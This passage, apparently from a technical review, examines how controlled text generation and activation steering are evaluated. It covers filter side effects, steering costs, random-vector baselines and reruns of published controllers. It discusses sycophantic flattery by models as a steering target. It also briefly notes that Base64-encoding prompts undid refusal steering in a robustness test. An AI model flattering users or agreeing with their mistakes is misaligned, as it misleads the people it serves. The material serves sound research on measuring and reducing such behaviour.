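Perplexity and distinct-n can expose broken or repetitive text, but neither can show that control changed only what it was meant to change. Suppose a controller turns "The lake is deep, cold and closed to swimmers" into "The lake is warm, peaceful and perfect for swimmers". The new sentence is fluent and repeats no word, so it would do well on both measures, but it is false and could get someone hurt. Both measures would also miss DExperts' tendency to turn texts towards films, as long as the writing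 was fluent and varied.

### What filtering cost a language model

Researchers can learn more by testing the controlled model on text that people wrote. The usual measure is loss, the logarithm of perplexity. If control raises the loss on some kind of text, the model has become less likely to write that kind of text.

Welbl and colleagues measured loss for the models they had trained on filtered web pages. The table compares the model trained with the strictest filter to one trained with no filter, and also includes a much smaller model trained with no filter.

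| Model | Least toxic web pages | Most toxic web pages | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, no filter | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, strictest filter | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| 417 million parameters, no filter | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

Overall, the filtered model's loss was roughly that of a model less than a third its size. The 34 per cent rise in loss on the most toxic pages was largely intended. The 7 per cent rise on the least toxic pages was a side effect, as was the fall in accuracy from 50.1 to 34.9 per cent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Some of this decline in performance may come from having less data, since the filter removed most of the documents, although Welbl and colleagues saw no signs of overfitting.

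Human raters noticed almost no difference in samples of up to 100 tokens. With the filter, the average score fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for comprehensibility and from 0.92 to 0.90 for consistency with the prompt, and stayed at 0.98 for grammar. A short sample shows whether the model can write a decent sentence about something, but not which subjects it has become worse at.

Filtering also raised the loss more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more for actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, but its loss rose the most. The loss also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for those in White-aligned English. The filter's errors probably contributed to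 this difference. Perspective scored 27.9 per cent of the tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4 per cent of those in White-aligned English, so a filter based on its scores removes more of the text in African-American English.

### How a whole subject can disappear without raising the loss

Loss can reveal a bias like this one, but a small change in loss doesn't show that there is none. Welbl and colleagues prove it for a filter that works on finished texts. The model writes a text x with probability p(x), and the filter accepts it with probability c(x). If the filter rejects the text, the model tries again. The accepted texts then have the probabilities

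p′(x) = p(x) · c(x) / Z

where Z is the overall share of texts that the filter accepts. Suppose that even a flagged text has a chance ε of getting through, so c(x) is never below ε. Since Z is at most 1, p′(x) is at least ε · p(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens n gives

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

With ε = 0.1 and n = 100 the limit is 0.023, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to about 20.5. Now let the filter flag every text about one group, and suppose that 5 per cent of the model's texts were about that group. The filter rejects nine in ten of them, and their share of the output falls to

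0.05 × 0.1 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 0.5 per cent

The subject has become ten times rarer, while the loss has risen by an amount that most researchers would call negligible. Removing the subject almost completely raises the loss only a little more if the texts are long. With ε at one in a hundred million and n = 1,000 tokens, the increase is at most 0.018. It is this small because the filter's penalty applies once per text and is averaged over all the tokens.

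The proof covers only filters on finished texts. Filtering the training data could in principle hide a bias in the same way, although in this study it raised the loss noticeably. Welbl and colleagues therefore treat a large gap between groups as evidence of bias, but not a small one as evidence of fairness. Counting how often the output mentions each group, with and without the controller, would show directly whether the controlled text leaves a group out.

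### Overshooting the request and drifting off it

When the other attributes are measurable, researchers can check them one by one. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* does this for rewriting. It treats each text as a point with one coordinate per attribute, scaled from 0 to 1. The attributes are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and fixed formulas compute all four, so no judge is involved. Call the original text z₀, the requested point z\* and the rewritten text ẑ. The steering error is the distance from the result to the request:

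e = z\* − ẑ, steering error = ‖e‖

To find out what kind of error it is, let u be the direction of the requested change, (z\* − z₀) / ‖z\* − z₀‖, and split e into a part along u and a part at right angles to it:

miscalibration = |e · u| / ‖z\* − z₀‖

orthogonality = ‖e − (e · u)u‖ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration is how far the text overshoots or undershoots the requested change, relative to the size of that change. Orthogonality is how far the text moves perpendicular to the requested direction, relative to the total distance it moves.

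Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3, about sixth-grade level, and a formality of 0.4. The user asks for a difficulty of 0.6 and no change in formality, but the rewrite comes out at 0.7 on both. It would pass a test that checked only whether the text had become harder to read, but its error is (−0.1, −0.3), with a length of 0.32. The rewrite overshot the requested increase of 0.3 in difficulty by 0.1, so miscalibration is 0.33. The text moved 0.4 in difficulty and 0.3 in formality, a total distance of 0.5, so orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

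The study made 2,048 requests, each to change three of the four attributes. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, so a typical rewrite moved about as far off the requested direction as along it. Some of this drift was in the requested attributes, since changing formality too much and length too little also counts as drift. But the model also changed attributes that the request left out. When asked to make text harder to read, it tended to make the text more formal too, even if the request did not mention formality. Newer models may do better, though in this study larger and newer models mostly reduced miscalibration and hardly reduced drift.

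Low drift alone does not show good control, because a model can avoid drift by copying the original text. In a simpler version with two attributes, Llama-3.1-8B returned the text unchanged for 13 per cent of requests. Further training that rewarded only low orthogonality cut it from 0.147 to 0.025 but raised miscalibration from 0.986 to 1.463, which is worse than the score of 1 for returning every text unchanged.

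### What steering costs in other abilities

Activation steering doesn't change the trained weights, but it may still affect the model's other abilities. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Most of these methods steer activations, and the rest use prompts or fine-tuning. Each method had to make the model's answers express a given concept, usually one of 500. GPT-4o-mini scored answers of up to 128 tokens from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept.

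Eleven other scores covered relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, maths, following checkable instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. (Three further measures dealt with other languages and with the data needed to build the controller.) For each of the eleven, the loss is

d = (score without steering − score with steering) / range of the score

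with the sign reversed where a lower score is better. The overall side effect is the average of the eleven losses.

A-PSR, a method that learns a vector for every layer and adjusts its strength at each token, raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger. Its overall side effects, measured as the average fall in the other scores, were 11 and 12 per cent of those scores' range. Any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt written by another language model also caused more side effects.

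That comparison gives all eleven scores equal weight, so Yang, Jiang and colleagues repeated it with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8 per cent of sets, no method beat the prompt on both counts when every weighting was equally likely. When a few scores carried most of the weight, the same was true in about 90 per cent of sets. The result is therefore robust for these models, but the average can still hide a serious loss. With equal weights, a controller that lowered the maths score by 22 percentage points and changed no other score would have an overall side effect of only 0.02.

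Side effects also tended to grow when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. With HyperSteer, which uses a separate network to produce the vectors, the concept score on the smaller model still rose by about 0.8 out of 2. But the loss of relevance more than doubled, from 0.34 to 0.72, and the loss of fluency almost tripled, from 0.16 to 0.45. Checking only the concept score would have suggested that HyperSteer worked equally well in every language.

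Raj's limit on lost accuracy works like a budget. For each strength α he measures the change in accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, and takes the lower end Lₖ(α) of each confidence interval. With a budget ε, he chooses the strength with the largest gain in behaviour among those for which

min Lₖ(α) ≥ −ε

The results for different budgets form what he calls the behaviour–capability frontier. The table covers 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, and the chosen settings stayed the same for the new questions.

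| Permitted loss of accuracy | Combinations with any steering | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, so most of the failures concerned accuracy. Not all of these failures show real damage, because a harmless vector could easily fail. If steering changed 4 per cent of 1,500 answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, the average change in accuracy would be zero, but the confidence interval would still include a loss of about one point.

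The side effects outside the three protected tests are more worrying. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points, though the test had only 64 problems and the fall was clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 6.63 per cent. One possible reason for the larger fall on GSM8K than on the protected tests is that a single mistake can ruin a maths solution with many steps, whereas the protected tests only require choosing among given answers.

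*FaithSteer-BENCH* also fixes the strength in advance, but chooses it for control alone, with no limit on side effects. It sets pass marks for control, general ability and how much of the control survives a change in the prompt. On refusal, it reports results for CAA and a method called ITI on four models. All eight combinations failed on control. On general ability, CAA passed with every model and ITI failed with every model. ITI was tested at the strength that maximises control, so a weaker setting might have passed on general ability.

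Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed the third test, and this is weak evidence of good control, because it started with less control than CAA on Llama-2-7B. The hardest change was to encode the prompt in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits. Every combination then gave the refusing answer an average probability of about 0.5, roughly what guessing would give. CAA on Llama-2-7B fell from 0.77 and kept 66 per cent of its score, while CAA on Gemma-7B fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and kept 83 per cent.

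### Would any push of the same size do it?

A steering vector can raise its target score even if it has little to do with the attribute it is named after. Adding any large vector disrupts the model, which may, for instance, make it agree with users less often. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested for this in Qwen3-14B by comparing a CAA vector meant to reduce sycophancy with 960 other vectors.

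For a fair comparison, the vectors have to disturb the model equally. Equal length isn't enough, because the model is more sensitive in some directions than in others. Luo and colleagues instead used unrelated prompts and measured how far each vector shifted the next-token probabilities from p to q:

KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

This is zero when nothing changes. They scaled every vector until the average was about 0.1, then measured how far it moved the model's preference away from the sycophantic answer. There were three kinds of comparison vector, with 320 of each:

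- vectors in completely random directions
- random mixtures of the eight directions in which the model's activations vary most
- vectors built from the same examples as the CAA vector, but with a coin toss for each pair of answers to decide whether to add or subtract the difference

The coin tosses are meant to remove whatever the pairs have in common. The CAA vector's effect was 4.23. The table's last column uses the cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

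| Comparison vectors | Effect that 5% exceeded | Larger effect than CAA | Cosine with CAA of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random mixtures | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Coin toss | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

Random vectors of this size had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the apparent control. The direction still mattered, because reversing the CAA vector moved the preference by 3.90 the other way. But many directions would work nearly as well, since vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 with the CAA vector produced 73 per cent of the effect.

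The CAA vector beat the first two groups at the strict threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance, but not the coin-toss group. That result is weaker evidence against the CAA vector than it sounds. If every pair of answers differed by exactly the same vector, randomly adding and subtracting copies of it would only change its length or reverse its direction. Real pairs differ less uniformly, but enough of the shared direction survived that all four vectors with a larger effect than the CAA vector had a cosine above 0.8 with it. Their success therefore doesn't show that an unrelated vector would work. Using more pairs doesn't solve the problem, because the shared part and the rest shrink at the same rate.

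Raj made similar comparisons and found a clearer difference. The CAA vectors produced an average gain of about 12 points, while random vectors of the same length, vectors with shuffled labels and random vectors with the same KL all averaged close to zero. However, these averages combine steering towards a behaviour with steering away from it. If a random vector always made the model less sycophantic, it would count as a gain in one direction and an equal loss in the other, so the average would be zero. Raj's averages therefore don't rule out an effect like the one in Qwen3-14B, although that effect comes from only one behaviour at one layer.

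Luo and colleagues also tested what the vector did when the user was right. For each of 64 science facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user believed a wrong answer and one in which the user believed the correct one. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with two scoring methods each, and in all four cases steering raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them it also lowered that score when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the model disagree with the user more rather than answer more accurately. But when people rated written answers, steering made DeepSeek's answers correct 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, with no loss when the user was right, and hardly changed Qwen's.

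### Side effects that may belong to the attribute

Some changes to the text may be impossible to separate from the requested one. A toxicity filter has to make insults less likely, and a model that must mention islands in every answer will sometimes stray from the question. Counting these changes as damage would penalise a control method for doing what was requested.

For harder text and greater formality, the objection doesn't hold, at least as *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* measures them. Reading difficulty depends on the length of words and sentences, and formality on the mix of parts of speech. The grade level is

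0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

One request asked for a text to become more formal but easier to read. The original averaged 22.5 words per sentence and 1.1 syllables per word, which gives a reading grade of about 6. Llama-3.1-8B made it more formal by using longer words, averaging 1.7 syllables, and the grade rose to 13. After reinforcement learning that rewarded a small steering error on both attributes, the model still used longer words than the original, averaging 1.4 syllables, but it cut the sentences to 12.5 words, which kept the grade just under 6. The study chose this example for its large improvement, so it shows that a model can separate the two attributes but doesn't show that models usually do.

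Where no formula is available, comparing controllers can help show whether a side effect is inseparable from the attribute. If it were, every controller that achieved the same level of control would cause it to the same degree. The next table gives some of Yang, Jiang and colleagues' results for the smaller Gemma model with English prompts, all on scales from 0 to 2. S-PSR is the version of A-PSR that steers at a single layer.

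| Controller | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| S-PSR | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The first three controllers express the concept about equally well, but their losses of fluency differ by a factor of about twenty. The written prompt does better on all three measures, so most of the others' losses were avoidable. A-PSR reached a higher level of control, with a gain of 1.31 and a loss of 0.48 in relevance. Neither prompt expressed the concept that strongly, so this test doesn't show whether another method could reach the same gain with less loss.

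The effect of Welbl and colleagues' filter on text about Hispanic Americans is easier to judge, because such text isn't toxic in itself. They think less biased classifiers might avoid much of this harm. Other losses are unavoidable, since a summary half as long must leave something out. It is still worth checking whether the controller drops a safety warning or just an advertising slogan.

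## Reruns under shared conditions and simpler baselines

Papers on controlled generation use different prompts, judges and text lengths, so researchers can't tell from their scores which controller is better. They can learn more by rerunning several controllers under the same conditions and including a simple alternative, such as asking a model in plain words for the text they want. But reruns can go wrong too, and the largest discrepancy in the broadest one probably arose because a controller was switched off.

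### Twelve systems under one set of conditions

For *A Comparative Study*, Michela Lorandi and Anya Belz searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language technology, in September 2023. They found 110 papers that proposed a new model or control method, and 44 of these dealt with controlling sentiment, topic or the inclusion of given keywords. Only ten of the 44 came with both public code and trained models. They dropped two whose topics didn't match the others'. They added two widely used systems from outside the archive and two models controlled only by prompts, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat. The final twelve systems included CTRL, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts.

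Each system generated one text per combination of prompt and requested attribute, with three random seeds. The prompts were the 35 from PPLM, the 5,000 neutral ones from the DExperts experiments, 1,571 story openings and 625 captions. Three ready-made classifiers classified the texts by sentiment and another three by topic, and the score is the average of the three success rates. Eight scores could be compared with those in the original papers.

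| System and attribute | Prompts | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | PPLM's | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | PPLM's | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| BOLT, sentiment | PPLM's | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM, sentiment | PPLM's | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| DExperts, sentiment | Neutral | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| DisCup, sentiment | Neutral | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| Prior CTG, topic | PPLM's | 97.8% | 89.7% |
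| CAT-PAW, topic | PPLM's | 49.1% | 76.5% |

Five of the eight scores fell, and Lorandi and Belz conclude that most systems do worse than their papers reported. But if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, five or more would fall 36 per cent of the time. The size of the changes is more striking. The correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.31, which is not statistically significant for eight pairs.

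Two of the three increases may come from easier conditions. The rerun put the name of the requested attribute in front of PPLM's prompts, and that name alone could have influenced GPT-2. For topic control, the rerun tested CAT-PAW only on science and technology, where scores were generally highest.

### Scores at the level of chance

DExperts' new score is almost exactly the 50 per cent that an uncontrolled model gets when half the requests are for each sentiment. The rule extends to any number of labels. Suppose the model ignores the request, and a classifier gives label i to a share rᵢ of its texts. If the test requests each of k labels equally often, the success rate is

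(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k = 1/k

because the shares add up to one.

Over all the prompts, DExperts scored 50.5, 50.3 and 50.4 per cent on the three classifiers. One possible reason is that the appendix lists the control strength as α = 0.0, whereas Liu and colleagues used 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative. At α = 0, DExperts is the same as GPT-2, so the control signal may not have been active in these runs. The zero could be a misprint, but then the chance-level scores would need another explanation.

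Leaving out DExperts raises the correlation over the other seven pairs to 0.74, just short of the usual standard for significance. The average score for those seven is also 1.5 points higher in the rerun than in the original papers. So the rerun gives good reason to distrust individual published scores, but little reason to think the field as a whole exaggerates them.

The results for Multi CTG, a system that controls several attributes at once, look suspicious for the same reason. Lorandi and Belz asked for texts with one of two sentiments and one of four topics. The texts had the right sentiment in 50.1 per cent of cases (50 expected by chance), the right topic in 24.9 per cent (25 by chance) and both in 12.5 per cent (12.5 by chance).

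The same researchers had already got this system to work in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (Lorandi and Belz, 2024), which reran Multi CTG and Prior CTG with the inventors' code, PPLM's prompts and the original classifiers. Multi CTG scored 84.9 per cent on sentiment and 84.5 on topic, close to the published 86.7 and 84.8. In the later rerun, the requests may not have reached the program, or the evaluation may have matched texts with the wrong requests.

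The 2024 rerun also found reporting errors in the original work. According to the original paper, Perspective API had measured toxicity, but the inventors' script used a classifier trained on comments that they had also used to train the systems. Lorandi and Belz tried both and got closer to the published scores with the classifier. Even so, all five of their scores for avoiding toxicity were 3.7 to 6.2 points above the published ones, so exactly how the inventors measured toxicity remains unclear. Sentiment and topic scores differed from the published ones by at most 2.3 points, and all 31 pairwise rankings of the systems stayed the same.

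A rerun needs to include the uncontrolled model. A controller should match that model's score at zero strength and clearly differ from it at the published strength. Researchers can also reproduce one published result with the original prompts and judge before changing either. An even quicker check is to read a few texts written for opposite requests side by side.

The uncontrolled model is especially important when a test doesn't request every option equally often, because the 1/k rule then fails. PPLM, like CAT-PAW, was asked to write only about science and technology, and it scored 72.1 per cent over all the prompts. GeDi scored 84.0 per cent over four topics. These figures don't show how much either system improved on plain GPT-2, or which improved more.

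### How the scoring rule changes the result

GeDi's success rate on sentiment was 95.0 and 97.6 per cent when measured by two classifiers trained on film reviews, but 81.0 per cent when measured by a third trained on Yelp reviews. Prior CTG scored between 92 and 93 per cent on all three. Prior CTG ranks first and GeDi third when the three success rates are averaged, but taking the classifiers' majority vote on each text swaps their places, with GeDi at 97.4 per cent and Prior CTG at 92.4.

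The low score for GeDi probably reflects a fault in the Yelp classifier. When Lorandi and Belz tested the classifier on real Yelp reviews, it missed 27 per cent of the favourable ones, while the other two classifiers missed 12 and 3 per cent. GeDi did almost perfectly when asked for negative text. If all its negative texts passed, the Yelp classifier must have accepted only 62 per cent of GeDi's positive texts. This classifier also came from the inventors of Prior CTG. But majority voting is also biased, because the two classifiers trained on film reviews can outvote the third when they make the same mistake.

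Prior CTG's lower topic score may come partly from a stricter scoring rule. Its inventors used a separate yes-or-no classifier for each topic and ran only the one for the requested topic. A text about trade talks could therefore count as business or world news, depending on which they had requested. *A Comparative Study* ran all four classifiers and counted a text as correct only if the requested topic had the highest probability.

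Averages can be even more misleading when a user wants two attributes at once. Prior CTG got the sentiment right in 85.5 per cent of texts and the topic in 64.9 per cent, which averages 75.2. But only 53.9 per cent of its texts had both. If s and t are the two success rates, the share with both must lie between

s + t − 1 and the smaller of s and t

which here means between 50.4 and 64.9 per cent. The average of 75.2 is therefore higher than the joint rate could possibly be. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the joint rate would be 0.855 × 0.649, or 55.5 per cent, close to the actual figure.

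The choice of prompts also affected scores, and systems generally did better on PPLM's prompts than on the other sets. PPLM scored 82.2 per cent on sentiment with its own prompts and 73.8 over all prompts, and CAT-PAW's topic score was 76.5 with PPLM's prompts and 62.0 overall. Prior CTG was an exception, as its sentiment score was about a point lower on PPLM's prompts. Many papers use these 35 prompts, so their scores may be somewhat higher than the same systems would get on other prompts.

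### Perplexity and SLOR

Lorandi and Belz measured fluency in two ways. Perplexity penalises rare words even when they fit the sentence. SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, tries to correct for this by subtracting what the words would cost without any context. For a text of n tokens it is

SLOR = (1/n) · [ log p(text) − Σ log p(xᵢ) ]

where p(xᵢ) is the probability of token xᵢ by itself. Suppose a scoring model gives one sentence an average log-probability of −4 per token, and its words by themselves average −10. Another sentence uses rarer words, with averages of −6 and −12. The perplexities are 55 and 403, but both sentences have a SLOR of 6. Higher values count as more fluent.

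Perplexity and SLOR ranked the systems very differently. In the sentiment test, Falcon with a plain instruction came 11th of 13 entries on perplexity, with a score of 1,911, but fifth on SLOR. Because lower perplexity is better, the correlation between the two measures should be strongly negative if they agree, but it was −0.07. Without Falcon and Llama 2, it was −0.98. The choice of measure therefore hardly affects comparisons among the specialised systems, but it matters a great deal when a prompted model is included.

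Lorandi and Belz attribute this result to SLOR's correction for rare words, but a few texts with very high perplexity could have the same effect. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 20 and one has 190,000, the mean is about 1,920. SLOR averages logarithms, which reduces the influence of such outliers. Comparing median perplexities would help show which explanation is right.

Repetitive text can still score well on SLOR. CTRL had the highest SLOR in the topic test, at 15.0, but its distinct-2 was only 4 per cent, compared with at least 31 per cent for every other system.

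### Prompting compared with specialised methods

A simple baseline shows whether a specialised controller is worth using. Two such baselines are sampling several outputs and keeping the best, and prompting an instruction-trained model for the text. *A Comparative Study* concludes that specialised methods beat prompting, but the lead on sentiment was small: Prior CTG scored 92.6 per cent, DisCup 91.5 and GeDi 91.2, compared with 90.7 for Llama 2 with a plain instruction. Llama 2 scored well above PPLM, BOLT and CAT-PAW.

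Adding worked examples to the instruction made the prompted models worse. Llama 2 fell to 82.1 per cent and Falcon from 79.8 to 65.8 per cent. But the examples were poorly chosen. For the shorter prompts, the "positive" example was a sentence about tectonic activity on the Moon and the "negative" one described the size of a test sail. Neither expresses any sentiment, and the same two sentences were also used as examples for topics and keywords, so the result doesn't show whether good examples would help.

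On topics, Prior CTG scored 84.3 per cent and Llama 2 scored 55.6. Some of that lead may come from Prior CTG's familiarity with the judges' labels. Prior CTG and the judges were both trained on a news collection called AG News, while the instruction to Llama 2 asked for a "World" topic without explaining that this meant international news.

The clearest advantage for a specialised method was in keyword inclusion. C BART, which inserts and replaces words until the text contains the requested ones, included all four keywords every time. Llama 2, given a plain instruction, did so in 27.6 per cent of texts. But C BART scored 9.7 on SLOR, a measure of fluency, compared with 13.2 for Llama 2, so including every keyword probably made its texts somewhat less fluent.

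Human raters favoured prompting in an earlier comparison. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) tested four specialised methods on models with about 7 billion parameters. Each task used up to 50 prompts, and three people rated each text from 1 to 10 for the attribute. The table gives the average ratings for Mistral 7B. In the first two columns, only the plain-instruction method used the instruction-trained version of the model. In the last column, every method did.

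| Method | Non-toxic | Positive | World news |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 6.48 | 7.26 | 6.79 |
| Air-Decoding | 6.57 | 7.02 | 6.97 |
| DExperts | 7.22 | 7.39 | 7.20 |
| FUDGE | 7.38 | 7.63 | 7.14 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.42 | 7.57 | 7.21 |
| Plain instruction | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 |
| One of the researchers | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 |

A plain instruction beat all four methods and roughly matched texts that one of the researchers wrote. Using the instruction-trained version of the model doesn't explain this lead, because FUDGE and NeuroLogic did about equally well on both versions. Air-Decoding's text was rated less positive than uncontrolled text, even though classifiers had given the method 96 per cent on sentiment with GPT-2. DExperts beat the uncontrolled model on all three tasks, which suggests that its controller works when switched on, but its gain on sentiment was only 0.13 points, far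 too small to confirm the original 95 per cent.

Prompting did not win everywhere. On sensational news stories it scored 7.20, practically level with FUDGE at 7.18. Programs checked whether texts met the requests about length and grammar. A plain instruction produced texts of one to ten words 78 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for NeuroLogic, but exactly five words only 12 per cent of the time. NeuroLogic was better at writing exactly two sentences. No method wrote a text with exactly one noun.

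Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B are from 2023, so their results show little about how well current models follow such requests. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-5 followed 95.9 per cent of checkable instructions, which suggests that a current model would include four keywords far more often than Llama 2 did. The rerun does show that small specialised systems could match a much larger prompted model on a narrow task. Prior CTG, DisCup and GeDi needed 5 to 10 gigabytes of memory, while Llama 2 needed 138.

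Controllers can still be useful when prompted models perform better, because they might improve those models too. This is hard to test because most controllers need a model's internal activations or its full next-token probabilities, which companies often keep private.

### Prompting compared with activation steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting with activation steering on two instruction-trained Gemma 2 models. Each method had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers of up to 128 tokens. There were 500 concepts for most methods. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f), and the overall score is the harmonic mean

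3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

This is zero if any of the three scores is zero, so a fluent answer that is full of the concept but ignores the question gets 0. An ordinary average would give it 1.33.

The prompts were instructions written by another language model. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues used half the test instructions to choose the best of 14 strengths for each concept, then scored that strength on the other half. The table shows the average results across the two layers tested in each model.

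| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning that edits activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning with a few added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector learned from examples | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DiffMean, the difference of two averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

DiffMean uses the same basic idea as CAA. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into many features, each ideally representing one concept. The controller strengthens one of these features.

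Prompting tied with the best fine-tuning method on the smaller model but was far ahead on the larger one, because its score rose by half while most of the others hardly changed. If that pattern continued, prompting would be an even stronger baseline for current models, but two sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the test was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many of their features had poor labels. They relabelled features of the larger Gemma model using tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. For several groups of tags, steering then roughly matched the published LoRA score. It still fell short of prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels. The gap between steering and prompting nearly closed on the concept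 score alone, so most of the remaining difference was in relevance and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to some answers that clearly matched the concept.

They note that prompting may seem an unfair baseline because the model was trained to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to study what a feature does inside the model, but it doesn't matter to someone choosing a method for a product, who can use the instruction regardless of why it works.

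More recent steering methods have narrowed the gap with prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) introduced PSR, the method whose side effects Yang, Jiang and colleagues measured. PSR imitates what a successful prompt does to the activations, and the paper reports that PSR compares favourably with prompting on AxBench and at adopting a persona. Prompting remained better on IFEval, a set of more complex instructions that a program can check.

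In a comparison from October 2026, Xenos and colleagues tested their steering method, CCS, on three models. Prompting was still the strongest method on AxBench, but CCS did better in all three models on TruthfulQA, personality traits and emotions. The best method may depend on the attribute. An instruction can easily name a topic, but telling a model to be truthful doesn't tell it which answer is true.

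The results for CCS come from a fully tuned version. With one setting fixed for every task, it still beat the other activation methods in 11 of 12 model-task combinations, but Xenos and colleagues don't say whether it would keep its lead over prompting.

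## How to design a more convincing evaluation

Suppose a company wants its support assistant to stop flattering customers, and an engineer proposes using a steering vector. A short-continuation test could show that the vector makes flattery rarer in opening sentences, but the company needs to know whether the assistant will avoid flattery throughout its conversations and still give correct help. A convincing evaluation should be likely to expose the failures that short tests miss.

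### Write down a claim that can fail

"The vector reduces flattery" is only a claim of average shift. A claim of control in use has to name the prompts, the length, the strength and the failure rate that the company will tolerate. For example:

- The claim covers support conversations of up to ten turns, at one fixed strength.
- In at least 95 per cent of them, no answer praises the customer without reason or agrees with a mistake to please them.
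- The share of conversations with fully correct help falls by no more than two percentage points compared with the unsteered assistant.

Counting whole conversations sets a stricter standard than counting single answers. If slips were independent, about 99.5 per cent of answers would have to be free of flattery for 95 per cent of ten-answer conversations to contain none.

The engineer should write down these pass marks before seeing any results. Luo and colleagues did this for their anti-sycophancy vector, and they kept the verdict when the vector failed four of six comparisons, including all three on the inputs where it worked worst. A vector that makes a model continue English text in French passed the same test, which showed that the pass marks were not impossibly strict.

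### Choose prompts that can reveal a failure

DExperts made 94 per cent of continuations positive after neutral prompts but only 36 per cent after opposed ones, so the engineer needs several kinds of conversation:

- *Ordinary conversations* start from a random sample of real customer messages.
- *Opposed conversations* tempt the assistant to flatter. A customer might fish for praise, or proudly describe a repair that will damage the product.
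- *Unrelated conversations* give it nothing to correct. The customer is right, or only wants a delivery date.

The unrelated group can reveal whether a vector simply makes the assistant disagreeable. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends steering the model on tasks it already gets right at least 95 per cent of the time. If its accuracy collapses on these tasks, the vector has probably pushed the model towards certain answers without improving its reasoning.

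The evaluation should include a separate score for each group. If opposed conversations make up 5 per cent of real use, a vector that succeeds in 98 per cent of ordinary conversations and 60 per cent of opposed ones succeeds in about 96 per cent overall. The company would meet its target even though the assistant flattered two in five of the customers who most needed an honest answer.

Real examples of opposed conversations may be scarce, so a language model may have to write some. The wording of these prompts can reveal the target behaviour. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model write questions for each target behaviour and then rewrite them towards a related but different one, so that the questions would not prompt the target behaviour. Testing many different openings is more useful than generating many continuations of a few.

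### Fix the settings on separate conversations

If the engineer tries several strengths on the test conversations and reports the best, the score will be too high. Choosing the strength on a separate tuning set avoids this, and inspecting the vector's properties doesn't seem to be a substitute for tuning. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested, across 50 behaviours, whether steering worked better when the activations of positive and negative examples were further apart. The distance explained only 0.2 per cent of the variation in steering performance.

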